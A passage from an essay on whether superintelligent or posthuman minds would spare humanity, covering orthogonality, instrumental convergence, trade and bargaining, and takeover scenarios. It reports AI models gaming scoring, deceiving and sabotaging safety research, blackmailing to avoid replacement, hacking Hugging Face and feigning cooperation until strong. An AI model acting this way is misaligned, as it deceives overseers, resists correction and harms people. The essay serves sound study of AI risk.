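| Embryo selection | 20 to 25 years per generation | Several decades |
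| Iterated embryo selection | About 25 years after the first embryos | Several decades |
| Whole brain emulation | Days or weeks after the first success | Almost any, but it might start a hard take-off itself |

The nine months in *AI 2027* would leave time only for people to work in teams with AIs, and by the end the people would contribute very little. In a five-year soft take-off, a few thousand people might receive better implants. Enhanced children could grow up and do research during the transition only if it took decades, as Max More expected.

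But these waits can begin before the take-off. Parents are choosing embryos now, and some of the resulting children would be in mid-career if a take-off began in 2060, even one that lasted only 100 hours. Several forecasters now expect a take-off to begin in 2027, when these children would still be in nursery school.

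## Would posthumans care about humans?

Posthumans could destroy humanity without feeling any hostility towards it. When a power company floods a valley to generate electricity, its engineers usually have nothing against the mice that live there. Posthumans would be hostile only if they had a goal that people's suffering or death would satisfy, and few of the goals a machine might have would involve people at all.

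Stories tend to give machines human passions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the mistake with Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous, insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked why it would find her attractive. It would be just as odd for a machine to hate humanity, pity it or feel grateful to it, unless something in the way the machine was made had produced that feeling.

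The argument that indifference would be dangerous enough has four premises:

1. A mind can be vastly more intelligent than people without caring about them.
2. Its makers may give it the wrong goals, and a hard take-off leaves no time to find and correct the mistake.
3. More resources help with most goals.
4. People need some of the same resources, such as land, energy and raw materials.

If all four premises are true, a posthuman whose goals left people out would probably take what people needed to live, and they couldn't stop it. The first premise is only that such a mind is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, objects that people who worry about AI sometimes defend this possibility and then argue as if they had shown such a mind to be likely. Whether it is likely depends on how people make AI, which is the subject of the second premise.

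### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom already defended the first premise in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and take up some worthier purpose. Even if that were a law of human psychology, which he doubted, a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

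This was a fairly hopeful view at the time. If a superintelligence keeps the values it was given, its creators can influence what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought the mistake would be easier to make, writing that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that valued human welfare.

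Bostrom named the first premise the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess program's scoring so that it plays to lose, the program still searches just as many moves and plans just as far ahead.

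Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at planning, and that skill would make him powerful.

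### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Some people expect very intelligent minds to converge on the same moral truths. Yudkowsky held a version of this view in 1998, when he wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity rather than to humanity. He argued that superintelligent minds would be better than people at identifying the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated humanity, he thought, their reasons would be so compelling that any victim who became equally intelligent would agree. He admitted that if morality was not a matter of truth, he could be "suicidally wrong". He later changed his mind and became one of the best-known advocates of the opposite view.

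The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks moral convergence into three claims, all of which philosophers dispute:

- moral realism, the claim that there is an objectively true morality;
- a strong form of moral cognitivism, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is; and
- moral internalism, on which any such agent that learns it must act on it.

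He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". To show why the third claim matters, he imagines a machine that wants only to win games of Go. It might understand that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but unless this knowledge changed what it wanted, it would carry on with its plan.

Even if all three claims are true, humanity might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour human survival. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we should maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that discovered that this was true would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to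 maximise pleasure, but a machine that was certain of its morality might see no reason to compromise.

Häggström is sceptical of moral convergence but doesn't dismiss it. He thinks it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero. He put the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%.

A hard take-off would also leave less time for moral convergence. People often take years to change their moral views, partly because they have to live with the consequences of the old ones. A machine that worked on ethics might think through the same questions in an afternoon. But if it became superhuman at programming and engineering first, it could do irreversible damage before it reached the moral insight that would have stopped it.

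### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think the usual argument for existential risk confuses two kinds of intelligence. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but say each is true of a different kind of intelligence.

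The first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one already has. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that knows only the chessboard is like the soldier and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think that broadly wouldn't also ask whether winning at chess matters.

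Häggström argues that a machine could question its goal, but would use that goal to answer. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its present one.

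He allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to smash the paperclip-maker and destroy paperclips unless it adopted the new goal, and promise it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal, because that would produce more paperclips.

Häggström admits that this reply works if the machine has a single, fixed final goal. If moral convergence is true, such goals may not be stable, so he can't use their stability to refute it. People reflect on their goals and revise them, though he suggests they do so because they don't know clearly what they want. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also challenges the idea of stable goals, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

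If that is right, a superintelligence's goals might drift, but not necessarily towards concern for people. Häggström describes a possibility, suggested by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that lies between the view that a mind can settle on almost any goal and the view that all minds settle on the true morality. There might be a limited number of stable goals, and where a mind ended up would depend on where it started, so its makers would have to start it close enough to a good one.

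Müller and Cannon's objection is strongest against the idea of a machine that excels at everything except recognizing that its goal is silly. It doesn't show that a machine that recognized this would care. They accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage, and that they could be wrong about the rest.

### Would most goals lead to the same behaviour?

The third premise comes from *The basic AI drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals might still be harmful. He said that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

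Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. His examples are survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi can't do it if someone switches it off, and it can calculate more digits with more computers.

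Even a modest goal might lead to unlimited demand for resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might use spare resources to count them repeatedly, because each count would make it slightly more certain that there were 32. If it had no other goals and no reason to conserve resources, it would never have a reason to stop.

In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the fourth premise, that people and machines would compete. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth because they occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise want things that people hardly use.

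But Bostrom argues that a mind with the right tools could use almost any matter or energy for almost any purpose, and that people might be both a threat to such a mind and a source of materials. Bacteria also survive partly because people can't get rid of them, but a superintelligence might be able to get rid of people. Whether doing so would be worth the effort depends on what people could offer it and what it would give up by sparing them.

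In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the third premise. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, stopping to gather resources would only delay a machine whose only goal was to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible.

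Gallow then supposes that nobody knows anything about a superintelligence's desires. He represents them as a number for each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for more desirable worlds, and picks the numbers at random. He finds that the superintelligence would favour only choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires the same, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

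A simple example shows where the last of the three biases comes from. Suppose that act A leads to one outcome, while act B lets the agent choose later from k others. If the desirability of each outcome is random, each of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore prefers B with probability

k / (k + 1)

which is 75% if k is 3 and 99% if k is 99. This looks like a reason to seek power, since power usually brings options. But Gallow warns that the two are different. With random desires, the outcome an agent likes best may well be one in which it no longer exists.

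Critics reply that Gallow's models don't include actions like gathering resources, so they can't show whether an agent would take them. Another objection is that his method treats the desirability of each possible world as independent of the rest, so an agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent with a recognisable goal values similar worlds similarly, so a steel mill that helps a paperclip-maker in one situation will probably help it in many others.

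Gallow also sets aside the fact that nobody chooses an AI's desires at random, and accepts that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task. Such training could reduce or increase the danger. A system trained to answer questions briefly might have little use for a power station, but one trained to complete year-long projects despite every obstacle might learn to secure money, computers and access in advance, because those would help with most of its projects.

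Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many kinds of agent would pursue it.
- Many kinds of agent would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control.

A catastrophe requires the third, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about governments. Most want power, but they may also care at least a little about people abroad, so they don't necessarily try to wipe out every rival.

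These examples show how much the third premise depends on the first. Thorstad has other goals that keep him from robbing banks. A machine that cared even slightly about people might be restrained in the same way, but the argument is about a machine that doesn't care about them at all.

In one of the mathematical models that Thorstad criticises, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) described an agent that divides the universe into regions, gives each region a value and tries to maximise the total. It moves resources out of a region whenever they would add more value elsewhere. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, it loses nothing by taking all the resources there. But even a small amount of concern could lead it to leave some, if the first resources in that region added much more value than the last ones elsewhere.

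The model shows what would happen if superintelligent machines were indifferent to humans, but not that they would be. Thorstad complains that such models usually include little about the machines' designers or the machines' understanding of morality. He also objects that they describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

### What the missing transhuman stage would have provided

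Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. One is to look at what its designers intended, if they were competent enough to achieve it. Another, if it began as a copy of a human brain, is to look at the person whose brain was copied. The third relies on instrumental convergence and works out what would be useful to almost any mind.

A person who became posthuman through enhancement would start with human attachments, perhaps including unenhanced parents, friends and children. They would already understand that pain is bad and that promises matter. Enhancement could still weaken these attachments, and Bostrom warns that copying or altering a brain could corrupt its values. Enhanced people could also be selfish or cruel, as people already are. But an enhanced person would have to lose or override their concern for others, whereas a synthetic mind would have such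 concern only if the way it was made produced it.

Without a transhuman stage, the outcome depends much more on the AI's designers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes one proposed solution, which is to give an AI human values before it improves itself beyond human control. This is difficult because human values are complicated and people can't say exactly what they are. Parents have the same difficulty, but their children share most of their biology and take years to grow up, which leaves time to notice misunderstandings.

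Good behaviour before a take-off would also be weak evidence of good goals. Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal is to calculate pi might cooperate with people while this was the best way to get more digits. If it later became strong enough to get more without them, its behaviour would change at once. People might see the first signs of this in a gradual transition while they could still stop the machine, but in a hard take-off it might go from too weak to rebel to too strong to stop before they noticed.

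Self-improvement would add a further risk, because each new version of the AI could lose any concern for people that the last one had. In the fixed-hardware model with a returns parameter of 2, software efficiency doubles nine times before doublings take less than 100 hours. If every doubling involved a redesign with a 1% chance of losing that concern, the chance of keeping it throughout would be about 91%. With a parameter of 1.2, there would be 27 doublings, and the chance would be about 76%. The 1% figure is invented, and an AI that cared about people would have good reason to make its successors care too, since Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals applies to good goals as well as bad ones.

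### Minds made from human writing

Bostrom wrote about machines that count grains of sand before anyone had built a large language model. Today's leading systems don't start as arbitrary minds, because they first learn to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. A model has to represent what people want, fear and consider wrong to predict what they will write next.

Thorstad cites studies in which existing AI systems reproduced a wide range of human moral judgements. These results weaken the old worry that a superintelligence might not understand why killing everyone would be wrong. They don't show what it would want, since a con artist can also predict moral judgements accurately.

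A more hopeful view is that models learn to behave like people as well as to describe them. A system that imitates a helpful, considerate person in nearly every conversation might keep doing so as it became more capable. It would then inherit something from humanity, as an emulated brain would, but from the writing of millions of people rather than one person's life.

A model trained on human writing can learn to imitate villains, because people write about cruelty and betrayal as well as kindness. Developers also train models further by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks. If cheating sometimes earns the reward, models can learn habits that no one intended. The more of a model's ability comes from this later training, the less its origin in human writing may reveal about its motives.

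Experiments have found both problems. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the model didn't become hostile. It seems to have learned from the other examples what kind of character it was supposed to be. This supports the view that models think in human terms, but it also shows that a small change in training can bring out a bad character instead of a good one.

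Later that year, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the deception and sabotage, although it still cheated. In another Anthropic experiment, models from several companies sometimes used blackmail when a fictional company was about to replace them. This apparent self-preservation may have other explanations, since the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and stories about threatened machines are common in the text that models learn from.

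The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence in one respect, because nobody designed it to test the agents' motives. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated, rather than to steal the answers.

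Indifference explains this behaviour better than hostility. The agents' apparent aim had nothing to do with harming Hugging Face, but they broke into its systems because that seemed likely to help. Gaining access to the internet and other computers also fits Omohundro's prediction that systems will acquire resources unless prevented. The aim was far from random, however, because training rewards models for high scores and the agents were trying to understand the scoring.

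The incident is much weaker evidence about what a posthuman would want. Hacking was already part of the agents' task. Agents that read the same messages may have followed one another, so the 700 participants may not be independent examples. An interest in scoring could be a final goal, a means to some other goal or just a habit from training, and each might develop differently in a mind that could redesign itself. People could still stop the agents, so the incident can't show what the agents would have done if nobody could.

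## Would posthumans gain anything by keeping humans?

Posthumans that cared nothing for people might still have selfish reasons to keep them alive. They might need human workers, profit from trade, or fear what people could do to them in a fight. Leaving people alone might also take almost none of their resources. Most of these reasons get weaker as posthumans learn to do more for themselves.

### Dependence on human labour

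A mind that became superintelligent in 100 hours would still have roughly the same power stations, factories and robots as when it started, so it would need people to keep the electricity on. This supports Benford's view that it would depend on everyone else for physical power, at least until it had its own infrastructure, as Vinge expected it would.

For Vinge to be right, machines would have to do every job that keeps other machines running. Robots would have to mine and refine metals, repair power lines after storms, and fix one another. Making chips would probably be the hardest job. A machine that prints the finest circuits has more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers, and a chip factory also needs extremely pure chemicals. If robots could do 99% of this work but the last 1% included an essential step, posthumans would still need people to do it.

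The new minds could go without new chips for a while. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 processors in 2024, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, about 9% of the processors would have failed in a year at that rate, and half in a little over seven years. Electricity is more urgent, because a grid needs attention every day.

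How long the mind needed people would then depend on how fast robots could build more robots. Suppose it started with a million robots capable of general manual work and needed a billion. The number would have to double about ten times, which would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month. So a hard take-off in software might end within days, but the mind might still need people for months or years. In a gradual transition, companies might have already built the robots, and people would have lost the protection of being needed before any machine was superintelligent.

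Even while it lasted, a posthuman's dependence on humans would protect some people much more than others. The posthuman would need workers such as electricians and chip engineers, not everyone alive. It could get these workers' help by paying them, threatening them or hiding who they were working for. It would also have good reason to seem friendly until its robots were ready to replace them.

### Trade

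People might still be useful to machines that were better than them at everything. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why a rich country gains from trading with a poor one. In this invented example, a machine and a person can each spend an hour on research or on repairs:

| | Research in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Research given up for each repair |
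|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 units | 10 | 100 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

The machine is a thousand times better than the person at research and ten times better at repairs. Each repair takes it six minutes, in which it could have done 100 units of research. Both gain if the machine gives the person 50 units of research in exchange for doing the repair. The machine spends three minutes producing those units instead of six on the repair, and the person gets 50 units for an hour's work instead of one.

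Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that trade of this kind could continue long after machines surpassed people at every task. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It hires people to maintain its servers, and pays them in things like vaccine formulas, because doing the maintenance itself would leave it less time to find primes. As the AI became more capable, its time would become more valuable, giving it more reason to hire help.

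The example leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the machine could use them to gain 30 extra minutes of computing for every hour the person worked. Hiring the person for that hour saves the machine three minutes, so it would gain ten times as much by taking the land and energy. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but it doesn't show that trade is better for the machine than taking what the person needs to live.

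Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. He also notes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth at least as much to the settlers as the trade.

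Rough figures suggest that feeding people takes a lot of land that could power computers instead. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but the world uses around 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. If sunlight supplied 200 watts per square metre and solar panels captured a fifth of it, panels covering that area would produce about 80,000 watts on average, enough to run about 50 of today's AI chips and their cooling. A posthuman machine would gain from using that land to feed a person only if the person were more useful to it than the 50 chips.

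The land is worth that much only if the machine has spare chips to power. Salib and Goldstein therefore think the outcome depends on which resource is scarcest. If the AI is short of chips, it has reason to save computing time, and it can feed human workers with energy it has no better use for. If it is short of energy, it has reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. After a take-off that relied on better software, chips would probably be scarce, which would favour people. Once robots could build chip factories, energy might become scarce instead, although they suggest that a very capable AI might solve that problem with fusion.

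The machine would also compare people with any substitute it could make. If a robot could do the repair for one minute of computing time, a person could charge no more than that. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

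### Law and bargaining

Hanson thinks people could be safe even if they weren't useful. In his 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values", he compared a future full of superior machines to a country where someone might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it matters more that their neighbours respect their property than that they share their values. If the laws that kept peace among the machines also protected people, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

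This arrangement would protect humans best if taking their property put every machine's property at risk. But laws can protect one group and exclude another. European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while they took other people's land, and machines that were good at coordinating might agree to exclude only humans from protection. Hanson's proposal also assumes that many machines need laws to live together. If one project produced a single dominant mind, that mind would have no equals and so wouldn't need laws to keep the peace with them.

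Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems some legal rights before that could happen. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to stop that. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. People could promise not to switch AIs off, but the AIs would have little reason to believe them, because people would gain by breaking the promise.

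Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People and AIs could then make many small deals, and each side would lose the profits from future deals if it attacked. In their simplest example, a side that attacks first gets 10 points and its victim gets none. If both attack, they get 2 each. Every round of honest trade gives each side 4, so three rounds earn each side 12, more than the 10 from a successful attack.

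Peace isn't guaranteed even with these numbers, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The example also works only if an AI that attacks in the third round ends up with 10 points in total. If it could keep the 8 points from two rounds of trade and then gain another 10, it would have 18, and waiting to attack would be its best plan. An AI that kept getting stronger would have even more reason to wait.

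Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its rights to grow stronger and attack later. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they used computing power. They also suggest that people prepare ways to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, because losing that production would hurt the AIs much more than it would hurt people.

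People's threat to fight could be valuable even if they would probably lose. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has a 50% chance of winning and that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. If the AI were instead 99.9% sure of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1% of resources, it could expect about 99.8% by fighting, so it should be willing to give people up to about 0.2% for peace. If the resources were the Sun's entire output, 0.2% would be more than four million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

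The problem would be getting the AI to keep its side of the deal. Once it had its own factories and nothing to fear, it could take the 0.2% back. Salib and Goldstein similarly say that granting rights to an AI would make no difference if it could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade.

In a hard take-off, it might take only days for an AI that was too weak to require a bargain to become strong enough to ignore one. No legislature could pass the necessary laws in that time, which is one reason to grant AIs rights early, as Salib and Goldstein recommend. But their plan also requires people to stop AIs from improving themselves unsupervised. If people could reliably do that, they could probably prevent a hard take-off anyway.

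### Separate niches

Humans and posthumans might not need an agreement if they lived side by side in different niches, as humans and bacteria do in Nielsen's comparison. He thought people might even use the machines, as they have used the fungus that produces penicillin, though he added that one could also say the fungus has used people.

Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live.

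Even first-rate posthumans would have to start on Earth, and their industry could make it uninhabitable without any conflict over land. People now use about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every month, it would reach about 20,000 trillion watts in ten months, or roughly a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If the energy came from fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 10°C.

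Separate niches would also require every superintelligence to stay in its own. Yudkowsky thinks competition between companies makes this unlikely. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, and such systems don't always stop where people expect. He cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and made it output the answer.

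### The cost of sparing Earth

A posthuman civilisation might eventually surround the Sun with collectors to capture all its light, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a gap for Earth would cost very little. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. Its share is therefore

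r² / 4d² = (6.4 million m)² / (4 × (150 billion m)²)

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Some people who want faster AI development conclude that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault can easily spare that much, but he would give it to a stranger only if he wanted to. Likewise, a mind with no interest in people would not give up even Earth's small share of sunlight for them. A mind that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to support them, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

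Paul Christiano starts from a different premise, that an AI might care about people very slightly. Replying to Soares, he guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on strangers, on the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He expected AIs to have similarly untidy preferences, so he thought complete indifference was far from certain. But a slight wish for people to be dead would matter just as much. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

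Yudkowsky's reply holds for a mind that doesn't care about humans at all, but Christiano doubts that such a mind is the likely result. Soares agrees that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save the people who already exist. Someone who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered, and an AI might similarly replace people with something it liked better.

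Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because they have built one superintelligence and might build a rival. Another commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

The main disadvantage of sparing people might be delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would ruin the climate, and protecting the climate would mean building more slowly or moving industry off the planet first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

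That estimate of what the AI would lose by sparing humans assumes it has no rivals. If two AIs were fighting and each could double its industry every week, the one that waited four weeks would end up with a sixteenth as much as the other. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. Mercy therefore requires the least sacrifice when there is only one posthuman, whereas Hanson's shared law needs many.

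Greenblatt also suggests that an AI that cared slightly about people might fail to keep them alive because it was impatient or never got round to it, as people and organisations often neglect things they care little about. If AIs took over, he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. After also accounting for AIs that might kill people during the takeover or because they actively wanted to, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

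He calls these rough guesses. A commenter who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter thought that developers who could get an AI to care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover.

Even if humans survived, posthumans might not leave them alone. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter.

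### Stronger minds

I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased in 1993 as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge thought the idea was wonderful but said most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what anyone would gain by following the rule.

An AI about to build a more intelligent successor could try to give it the same goals, rather than keep humans in the hope that the successor would show the AI similar kindness.

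A superintelligence might have more reason to be cautious if it wasn't sure it was the strongest mind in existence. It might one day meet aliens who disapproved of what it had done, or it might be living in a simulation. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, then reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

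Even a small suspicion that it was being tested might be enough for an AI to keep humans. If it put the chance of a test at one in a million, and the reward for kindness was a thousandth of the universe, its expected gain would be a billionth of the universe. As a fraction, that is about twice the share of the Sun's output that Earth receives.

The same calculation could justify almost anything, since someone might be running simulations that reward AIs for expanding as fast as possible. The AI would need a reason to think that testers who reward mercy were more common or more generous. Christiano's suggestion gives one, because any species that might lose control of its AI would benefit from a practice of rewarding mercy. Greenblatt warns that most of those who could offer resources in exchange for human survival might have better uses for them, though he adds that a tiny fraction could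 be enough.

Soares has little faith in such schemes and called one version "mumbojumbo". He doesn't rule out people ending up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and he thinks an AI might save records of human brains to sell to aliens. But it would need only the records for that, so it could scan everyone, kill them, and wait for a possible buyer.

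## Would a gradual transition be safer for baseline humans?

A gradual transition could end with minds just as powerful as those in a hard take-off, and unenhanced people would be just as unable to resist them. But people would first have years or decades to notice mistakes and change the rules, and some might become posthuman themselves. Wars could also break out during those years, or unenhanced people could lose influence so slowly that nobody could say when it happened.

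### The case for a slow transition

Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft take-off, but in his 2005 talk he found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one. He thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, so he put his hopes in intelligence amplification. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity. The internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and offer advice. He thought humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom, but consulting it takes much longer than the 100 hours a hard take-off might last.

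Correcting a global mistake takes longer still. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments did not agree to limit the gases until 1987, even though having only a few manufacturers to deal with made the task easier. A five-year take-off would count as soft, but it would end well before governments working at that pace could agree on a response.

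In a slow take-off, rivals would probably have time to copy each other's work, so several companies and countries would have machines of similar ability. If one machine turned on people, the others might resist it. People could also compare designs and abandon the ones that behaved badly.

If enhancement advanced quickly enough, some of the most capable parties might be human. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. The people on those teams, and later people with real enhancements, would live under the same laws as everyone else and have unenhanced friends and relatives.

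However, delay would mean more deaths. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) noted that about 150,000 people die every day and equated a week's delay in life-extending technology with a million avoidable deaths. At that rate, a ten-year delay would mean about 550 million deaths. This is a reason to hurry only if the resulting posthumans would help people. A soft take-off also might not finish later than a hard one, because it could start earlier.

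### Conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought enhanced people might be more dangerous than machines. As Vinge paraphrased him, human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

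Vinge accepted all but the last part of the objection. Since nobody could ban secret military research, he suggested encouraging public research on amplification and letting as many people as possible benefit from it. Both measures would make it harder for one person to get far ahead, but only if the take-off was slow enough for new tools to spread.

Gannis compared people with machines that nobody had built. Today's leading models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human aggression without human attachments. A mind with neither aggression nor attachments could still destroy people through indifference.

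In a passage quoted in Reason's *Transhumanism*, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi write that posthumans will probably see ordinary people as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might expect this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and Andrews wanted an international treaty that would make human cloning and inheritable genetic changes crimes against humanity.

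James Hughes, in *Beyond The Human Race*, doubts that people will divide into enhanced and unenhanced camps. People with pacemakers or vaccinations don't think of themselves as a separate kind of being. He compares the prediction to a sixteenth-century peasant's worry about how monarchists will cope with "post-monarchists". Most people today could be called post-monarchists, but their political factions have nothing to do with monarchy. He expects the real dispute to be between people who want everyone to have access to enhancement and those who would deny it.

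This reply works best for modest enhancements. Hughes says that nobody has proposed posthumans who couldn't communicate or form moral relationships with people, but Roden's hyperplastic agents might be an example. Hughes also points out that Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, which blurs the boundary of humanity, but this didn't keep the Neanderthals from dying out about 40,000 years ago.

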